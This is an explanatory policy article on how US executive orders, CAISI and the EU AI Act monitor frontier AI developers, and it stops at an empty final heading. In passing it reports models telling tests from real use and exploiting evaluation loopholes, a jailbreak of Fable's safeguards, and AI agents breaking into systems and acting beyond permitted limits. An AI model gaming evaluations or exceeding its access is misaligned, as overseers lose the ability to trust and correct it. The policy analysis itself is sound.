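# Monitoring AI progress by law, and a public agency that reports on it

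## What legal monitoring of AI progress means

Legal monitoring of AI progress means using law to obtain regular information about the most capable AI systems, including what they can do, how their developers use them and what goes wrong. For most of the field's history, governments learned this from company announcements and academic papers. That changed in 2025, when the European Union's duties for general-purpose models took effect and California and New York enacted reporting laws. A related idea is for a public agency to use this information to publish regular reports on the state of AI, much as a statistical office publishes inflation figures.

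### Models, compute and evaluations

A general-purpose AI model is software that has learned patterns from a very large body of data and can therefore do many kinds of task, from summarising a text to writing computer code. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Few companies can afford to train one, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

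Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it in advance, and because models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. But the link between training compute and capability has weakened. Bengio and colleagues note that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from refinement after the first stage of training and from extra computation while a model is in use. This is one reason for the disputes over coverage thresholds, which are the levels of compute, revenue, spending or capability above which a legal duty applies.

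An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. Testers might give a model several hundred programming problems and record the share it solves, or spend weeks trying to find prompts that get past its safeguards.

### What company announcements leave out

An AI developer decides when to announce a model and which tests and figures to publish. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), a study of monitoring options for the British government, accepts that there can be good reasons to withhold such information, but points out that doing so lets private companies decide what the state knows about cutting-edge systems.

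AI companies have since become less transparent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual academic scoring of developers, reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens after release. The large developers ranked near the middle. The index suggests they want to avoid a bad ranking but have little reason to seek a very good one.

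Announcements also come late, because a company can use a model internally before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that outsiders notice little of this use because it produces none of the user reports, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors that follow a public release. Yet the internal version may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions, such as the ability to edit a company's code or start training runs. Private trackers cannot fill the gap. The research group Epoch bases its database of notable models on published information and estimates drawn from it, so it misses models that nobody has announced.

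### The 2021 proposal

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI. Jess Whittlestone was then at a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, and Jack Clark was at the AI company Anthropic. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually, so that changes become visible. They took economic policy as their model, observing that governments use inflation figures to guide it but learned about AI by occasionally convening experts.

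They wanted governments to follow three things.

- **Research activity.** Officials would count papers by field and country, follow scores on standard tests, and watch inputs such as compute and datasets. Comparing two tests can reveal more than either alone: ImageNet measures how well a system labels ordinary photographs, while a variant collects natural images that systems find especially hard, so a widening gap between the scores would mean that reliability was lagging behind capability.
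- **Technical maturity in areas of policy interest.** Examples were medical diagnosis for a health service and the tracking of pedestrians across cameras for a security ministry. Where good measures hardly existed, as in robotics, governments could pay for competitions to create them.
- **The effects of deployed systems.** Here a precedent existed. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found significant differences in performance between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous stream of such results in place of occasional audits.

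Under the proposal, government would set the objectives, keep the core data and tools, and contract out parts of the work to universities and companies. Doing the central work in-house would train civil servants to understand the technology and tie the results to policy decisions. The proposal acknowledges that a government might fund a measurement body that never connects with policymakers. It therefore recommends starting with small pilot projects, each for a department with a known need.

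They foresaw governments using monitoring to check deployed systems against regulation, publish rankings that reward better products, standardize impact assessments, compare national AI industries, direct research funding, and get early warning of risks and opportunities. They predicted that without monitoring, deployments would surprise policymakers, who would then pass hurried, uninformed laws, while industry would fund measurement that suited its own interests.

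In a footnote that now makes their proposal look dated, Whittlestone and Clark wrote that governments would analyse what was commercially available and would not seek privileged access to corporate information. They made some allowance for confidential exchanges about security threats, but the scheme as a whole relied on public material. This was a sensible way to save effort in 2021, when AI researchers published so much of their work.

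### The turn to unreleased models and automated research

Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute went further and suggested that the British government require standard disclosures, for example on compute, and ask leading laboratories to give notice when they began large training runs.

By 2026, attention had shifted to what happens inside AI companies. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes developers' growing reliance on their own models for AI research and engineering, and proposes what they should disclose publicly and in confidential reports to regulators. The worry is that systems nobody outside the companies can examine are helping to build the next generation, and so affecting how fast the whole field advances.

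Barnett (2026) expresses this worry most urgently in *The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. He asks what could leave governments unable to restrain AI development if they ever wanted to. One answer is the mere existence of a dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model, and ordinary training leaves many copies behind. A state could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted them all. Barnett considers a model dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, so a model could qualify by automating AI research well before it could do direct harm.

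He also argues that there is no clear point of no return, so officials may recognise a threshold only after passing it. At a minimum, he calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with protection for whistleblowers. Readers who think his fears are exaggerated can still accept the narrower point that a government relying on published research could not know that such a model existed.

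### Monitoring, diagnosis and control

People debating AI law tend to conflate three functions: monitoring, diagnosis and control. Monitoring means that the state obtains information. Diagnosis means that it publishes findings. Control means that it orders somebody to act, for example by delaying or withdrawing a model. A state can do any one of these without the other two.

One provision of California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is an example of monitoring alone. As Kwon and Casper describe it, developers send the state confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Filing a summary does not stop or change a model.

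The *International AI Safety Report* synthesises existing research and makes no specific policy recommendations. Governments commissioned it after a 2023 summit, and more than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members to its advisory panel. Its writers cannot compel companies to hand over data, and nobody has to act on their findings.

The clearest case of control came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and the company responded by switching both models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026),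 the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

The information that prompted the order seems to have reached the government through a chance phone conversation. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they sent him on to the Treasury Secretary, whom he reached the same day. The government also had other sources of information. Anthropic says it had worked with the US government on testing the safeguards before launch, and *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) quotes a source close to the company as saying that officials knew of the planned release and did not object. These official contacts had not prompted an order, and the government's letter set out no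 findings that an outsider could check. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported at the start of July that Anthropic had restored access to Fable after the government relaxed the controls.

In its protest, which was self-interested, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent and grounded in technical facts. On that view, an assessment of the technical facts was missing in June.

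### The argument for a public diagnostic

A public diagnostic is a regular official report on what AI systems can do, how fast that is changing and how certain the findings are. The case for one has four premises, all open to dispute: AI progress is fast, developers know more about it than outsiders do, policy needs shared facts, and a public body can supply them.

Tests provide strong evidence of rapid progress, at least on the tasks they measure. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. They also warn of an "evaluation gap", meaning that test results often overstate how useful a system is in practice because tests leave out much of the complexity of real work. Barnett, who is far more alarmed about the trend, agrees that benchmark results are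 hard to translate into a level of risk. Scores may therefore be rising faster than anything that should concern a legislator. This is a good reason to distrust a table of scores alone, but hardly a reason to oppose official reporting that includes attempts to measure the gap.

Developers know things that outsiders do not, such as which unreleased models exist and what their staff use them for, but their knowledge of the models' abilities is less certain. Bengio and colleagues found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could also miss a dangerous capability. In one small example, Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and a customer's researchers still found a way through, though Anthropic considers the finding minor. An agency that only collects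 developers' reports will miss whatever developers miss, so it needs its own testers.

The claim that policy needs shared facts is the easiest to abuse. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) recalls that calls for more evidence helped to delay regulation of tobacco around 1965 and of fossil fuels around 1985. It argues that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect certain risks systematically, and that the first regulations should be ones that actively produce evidence. Even then, facts may not settle much. Anthropic reviewed what it believed was the report behind the June order and concluded that other public models could do the same things. The premise holds up as a claim that shared facts improve policy, but not as a claim that policy must wait for them.

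The remaining premise is that a public body should do the monitoring. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, a government can compel disclosure by statute, companies may trust it with commercial secrets, and it is less likely to disappear than a small non-profit. But Kwon and Casper identify a circularity, in that regulators need information about internal systems to direct their oversight, and only oversight could force companies to provide it. Trust is also a problem. Kahn notes that, months before the June order, the same administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Even a careful technical finding about Fable would have met suspicion if it came from an office answering to those officials. Of the four premises, this one depends most on how a government designs the agency, and the best evidence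 on it comes from real institutions.

### Four questions for every case

The laws, bills, publications and incidents in the following sections differ so much that comparing them requires a fixed set of questions.

1. **Whom does the rule cover?** A duty can attach to a company or to a model, and it may or may not extend to models in internal use.
2. **What may the government obtain?** At one end is a summary that the developer writes about itself. Further along are raw evaluation results, access to the model before release, and inspectors on site.
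3. **What does the public learn?** A government can publish full findings, publish totals with the companies' names removed, or keep everything confidential.
4. **What action may follow?** The answer can be nothing at all, a fine for failing to report, or an order to withhold a model. Penalties for late paperwork and powers over the model itself are easy to confuse, and a law can provide the first without the second.

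## United States monitoring by presidential order, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, two American presidents tried to monitor frontier AI without a new law from Congress. Both used executive orders, which are written instructions to federal departments. An executive order can tell officials to use powers Congress has already granted, and it can invite companies to cooperate, but it cannot by itself create a legal duty for a company. President Biden used an old defence statute to require companies to report to the government. President Trump revoked Biden's order and relied mostly on voluntary cooperation from companies.

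### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Such tasks included helping non-experts to make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

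The power to demand this information came from the Defense Production Act, which lets the president ensure that American industry can supply the national defence. The president can obtain information under the Act "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that Biden was using a Cold War defence law for an order driven by much broader worries, including discrimination and job losses.

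The Commerce Department therefore had to justify its questions in terms of defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment already used AI, that the government needed to know which models were reliable and secure enough for that use, and that it had to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons. This reasoning works well for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, but it would have been much harder to apply to reports on employment or consumer harm.

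Two triggers decided who had to report.

- The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data the figure was 10^23, and the department planned a separate survey for those.
- The second was possession of a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations per second and network connections faster than 300 gigabits per second. The network speed was the department's proposed update to the order's own figure.

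A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days. A cluster half as fast would avoid the second trigger but could still set off the first by running for about 23 days. The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024. It was aiming the model threshold at the next generation of models, and noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below it.

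### What developers would have reported

The department first sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers, on 26 January 2024, less than three months after the order. The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have required a covered company to email the department each quarter about any qualifying training run or cluster, including those it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April, for example, would cover plans up to 15 October. The department would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would have 14 days to correct incomplete answers and seven days to answer any follow-up question. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

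The questions had to cover four subjects: current and planned training and its security; who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and how they protected them; the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous behaviour; and other matters of safety, reliability or national security. The department wanted to know about tests involving biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a model's ability to copy itself.

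Training triggered the duty to report, so a company would have had to report even a model it never released. This would have dealt with much of the problem of internal use that Kwon and Casper describe, at least for models above the threshold. The public would have learned almost nothing, because the Act prohibits publishing such information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the national defence. The proposed rule also did not let the department delay or change a model after reading a worrying report.

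The quarterly reports never began. The comment period on the proposal closed on 11 October 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the proposal as unfinished in mid-November. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could demand similar reports for as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

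### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Biden administration had also set up a testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025.

CAISI cannot require developers to provide their models, so it depends on agreements with them. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's list of the centre's work includes a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for federal agencies. The memorandum is meant to support the evaluation of AI systems that the government is considering buying. It gives the centre a little leverage, because developers that want federal business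 have a reason to cooperate.

CAISI's best-known publications are its evaluations of Chinese models.

- In autumn 2025 it tested three models from the company DeepSeek against four American systems on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. NIST announced in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* that the Chinese models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption.
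- In November 2025 it found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the company Moonshot AI, was the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* records.
- In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. On cost, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the model beat the most cost-competitive American reference model on five of seven benchmarks.
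- In July 2026 it joined the British government's AI Security Institute to test the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) the two bodies judged it significantly weaker than the most recent leading models. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 on 16 July but had not yet made its weights available for download.

CAISI also assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

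An estimate such as "eight months behind" is close to what a public diagnostic should contain. It summarises a set of scores in a form legislators can use, though it depends on which benchmarks and American models the testers choose. CAISI is also open to an obvious suspicion of bias, because it produced the first DeepSeek evaluation under a presidential plan that calls for federal assessment of foreign AI. The cost findings are some evidence against bias, since CAISI criticised DeepSeek on cost in 2025 but credited its next model with a cost advantage in 2026.

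All of these evaluations concern Chinese models. A practical reason is that Chinese companies often release open-weight models, which anyone can download and test without permission. Testing an unreleased American model requires the developer's consent, and the developer will want confidentiality. Results can still be published if everyone agrees, as in late 2024, when the institute and its British counterpart published joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, GPT-5 was included only for comparison.

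### The order of 2 June 2026

By 2026 the Trump administration wanted earlier access to models that were good at hacking. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, Trump was due to sign an executive order on this on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects", reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Mitchell calls the May draft broader than the signed order, whereas Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, describes the two as nearly identical.

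Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials first develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose.

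The 30-day period is a maximum, with no minimum, and it comes before early sharing with selected partners, which may itself come well before public release. Under Biden's process, a developer could calculate in advance whether a training run would pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. This process instead relies on secret tests, and a developer cannot know how its model will do on them unless the government tells it. A model that was dangerous in some other way, such as through extensive knowledge of biology, would not qualify on that ground.

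Participation is voluntary, and a developer that declines faces no penalty under the order. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials may share test results with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for telling the public.

The order does not mention CAISI, the testing body that had published evaluations. The Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and they must consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST. In this process, CAISI became at most an adviser to agencies that work largely in secret.

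The agencies had 60 days to design the framework. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the deadline as 1 August 2026. In November the trade publication MeriTalk still described the order as a voluntary approach, in contrast to a new House bill that would make reviews mandatory.

Section 3(c) limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause of the order preserves every power that agencies already have by law. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its export-control order against Anthropic. The government could therefore force a company to restrict a model, even though its new framework did not let it require any tests.

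### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on 29 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. They also agreed to work to prevent their systems from hacking other systems or gaining access to them in unintended ways.

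The accord is not legally enforceable. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". He had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had still not explained how it would monitor whether they kept their promises. An auditor might discover a good deal about a company's systems, but the findings help with government monitoring only if they reach an official, and with public diagnosis only if somebody publishes them.

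On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in many of their documents. On 4 October he announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads the group, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the federal personnel office.

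The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to recommend a role for the federal government. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, and suggest improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. That phrase suggests that the Force will look for better uses of present powers before it asks Congress for new ones. The review could still be valuable, since a group that includes the intelligence chief and the head of a consumer protection agency can find out what each part of government already knows. But it is a single report, and Trump has also told the Force to keep America ahead in AI.

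### Where CAISI sits now

CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It formally remains in the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to an office of the White House. The report cited two former officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. La Nación ran the article as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, and PBS News ran the same article as *AP sources* (2026), so neither independently confirms the other.

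Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could lead the centre to alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others argued that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

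There is better evidence that the centre has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, which is more worrying. In August, members of Congress began to ask why. The centre's partners have continued their work. On 28 October the data company Scale released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from that partnership. Others can use a benchmark to measure models, but the public cannot learn from it how any particular model performed in the government's own tests.

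### How far an order can go

Executive orders work fastest on the government itself. NIST last edited its general web page on AI on 30 September 2026, the day after Trump signed the order on terminology, and the page is now titled *Super intelligence*. Officials can act almost as quickly on companies when a statute already gives them the power, as they did with the survey of January 2024. Creating a lasting duty takes longer. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose quarterly reports and then had to invite comments, so the rule was still unfinished when Biden left office. If the department had issued a final rule in time, the next administration would normally have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it. Because there was only a proposal, Trump could revoke the instruction behind it with a signature.

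A presidential order can compel only what the statute behind it allows. Biden could demand detailed information because the Defense Production Act allowed it, but the Act also kept the answers secret. Under Trump's framework of June 2026, the government asks developers for the model itself, which is more useful than a written report, but they are free to refuse. Neither president required the government to publish anything.

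An administration can also end monitoring without revoking an order. CAISI continued through a change of president and two name changes, but its public reports stopped while it still had staff and a budget. A statute could at least set publication dates and require the agency to explain when it missed them.

Congress may soon ask for a report. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November 2026, and they and their allies plan to investigate subjects including AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If the Super Intelligence Force counts its 120 days from the announcement, its report will be due in early February 2027, about a month after the new Congress meets.

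## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union monitors frontier AI under the AI Act, which became law in 2024. Because the Act is a statute, a new leader cannot revoke it with a signature, as Trump revoked Biden's order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models through a department called the AI Office. Developers have had duties under those rules since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models and fine companies. No American statute written for AI gives a federal agency such powers.

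### Which models the Act covers

Under European Commission guidance, a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train. Every developer of such a model has duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. The duties that matter most for monitoring frontier AI apply only to developers of what the Act calls general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. In *Article 55*, a systemic risk is one specific to the most capable models that could harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread through the many products built on a model.

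The European Commission's online text of *Article 51* sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, counted over the whole of training. The law presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities" and therefore systemic risk. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order. Suppose a company plans to train its first frontier model with 3 × 10^25 operations and release it in Europe on 1 June 2027. The presumption would apply to that model.

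*Article 52* requires the company to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a passage in the Act's preamble, according to which developers should know before training ends that they will cross it, because they allocate computing power in advance. If our company decides the size of its training run on 4 January 2027, its notice is due by 18 January, possibly before training starts. It may argue in the notice that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If it sends no notice and the Commission learns of the model, the Commission can designate the model as presenting systemic risk.

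The Commission can also add a model below the threshold to this group if it considers the model equally capable or influential. The criteria, set out in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, its training data, its benchmark results and how many businesses use it. The Commission can also change the threshold, which is useful now that training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of answers that the Commission published in 2024, explains that the group should contain the most advanced models of the moment, so its membership may change as the field advances.

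Open-weight models are not exempt from the systemic-risk duties. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

Coverage is less certain for models that a company does not release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission says, in an official answer about its enforcement powers, that developers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A company planning a release therefore has to give early notice, while one that meant to use a model only for its own research could argue that the duties never applied. Barnett worries most about this kind of model.

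### What the Code of Practice adds

The developer of a model in the systemic-risk group has four main duties: to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its hardware against attack. The Act states these duties briefly, and *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out detailed procedures for meeting them. The EU brought in independent experts, including Samwald and Bengio, to draft the Code. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

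Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list includes none of the leading Chinese developers. Companies that do not sign are still bound by the Act and must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way. Signatories benefit because the Commission says that it will concentrate on whether they follow the Code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

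A signatory first writes a safety framework, which sets out how it will identify risks and decide whether they are acceptable. The framework divides most risks into tiers based on capability. It must also include an estimate of when the signatory will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. The AI Office thus receives each signatory's forecast of dangerous capabilities, along with the assumptions behind it.

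The second document, the Model Report, is the Code's main contribution to monitoring. In it, the developer must include:

- all evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, how it ran the tests, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with testers drawing out the model's full capabilities;
- a justification for considering the risks acceptable, and the conditions under which that justification would fail;
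- how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models;
- the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, and how future models may differ.

The entries on use and future development are unusually valuable. They require the company to describe, at least in outline, how far it relies on AI to build AI. It must also report new training methods or model designs that could change the risk across the field, such as a technique that makes it easier to spread training across many sites.

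For our hypothetical company, which has no framework yet, the calendar would look like this.

| Date in 2027 | Step | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold |
| 15 February | Approves its framework | Four weeks after notice, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February | Gives the AI Office the unredacted framework | Five business days after approval |
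| 1 June | Releases the model and files the Model Report | By the time of release |
| 22 June | Files the full report, if the AI Office accepted a delay | Up to 15 business days late, with an interim report filed promptly |
| 1 December | Files an updated report | At least every six months for a developer's most capable models |

The last step has exceptions, for example if the model has not changed or the company will release a better one within a month. Between regular updates, the company must revise the report whenever it has reason to think its safety justification no longer holds, such as after a serious incident.

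The AI Office may therefore know about a model for months before its release but receive the full test results only on release day or three weeks later. The Code does not require the company to wait for official approval. It commits the company to go ahead only if the company finds the risks acceptable under criteria it wrote itself.

The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident start when a developer learns that its model was involved, or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The 2026 breaches triggered this duty,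 and OpenAI notified the EU of the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the Commission can do

If our company's Model Report seems to lack detail, the AI Office can start with an informal dialogue. It can then send a request for information under Article 91, which the company must answer. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers do not show whether the company has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing, and it can demand access through an API (the software interface that customers use to send requests to a model) or by other technical means, including access to the source code. These powers are stronger than CAISI's, which depend on the developer's consent, but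 the AI Office needs a stated reason for each evaluation. Article 92 does not set up routine testing of every new model before release.

The law also gives the AI Office different investigatory powers over models and products. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a legal commentary, describes a separate power to inspect company premises and interview people there. This power covers AI systems that only the AI Office supervises, including products that a developer builds on its own model. The office could send inspectors to investigate a developer's chatbot, but it would have to rely on documents and technical access to investigate the underlying model.

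If a panel of independent scientists suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which may lead to an evaluation. The panel can also issue an alert about a model that it believes belongs in the systemic-risk group, and the Commission may then designate the model. An alert does not oblige the Commission to evaluate or designate a model. To find evidence, the panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer and share the answers. An implementing rule reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 15 Request for assistance of the AI Office* (2025) requires due regard for trade secrets when this happens.

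On 31 July 2026 the Commission opened a complaints channel for businesses that build on general-purpose models, and the AI Office also has a tool for whistleblowers. A business that finds a flaw in a model it has built on can use the complaints channel if it alleges a breach of the Act. This would be a more dependable route to the regulator than the phone call that preceded the June order against Anthropic.

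The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw the model or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request, giving misleading answers and obstructing an evaluation.

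### The first requests, August 2026

The Commission used its new powers within a month. According to Mondaq, the AI Office sent companies two sets of requests. In one, it asked about the safety and security of models, independent evaluations, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the companies, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. In the other, the office asked more than 30 companies for summaries of their training data and details of how they complied with copyright law. These companies had neither published such summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

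Sources disagree on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in their dealings with the AI Office, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the Commission had acted that week.

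Mätzler adds that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". A recipient could easily think they were optional, because companies are free to ignore the simple requests that the AI Office can send about AI systems. But Article 91 requires developers to answer requests about models.

The Commission then sharpened its tone. On 11 September, after reports of AI agents acting outside their permitted limits, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

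A month later the Commission was still reading the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that more than 30 companies, some Chinese, had replied about their safety and security measures. Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests, so fewer companies may have answered detailed safety questions. The requests did not themselves establish that anyone had broken the law.

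### What the public learns

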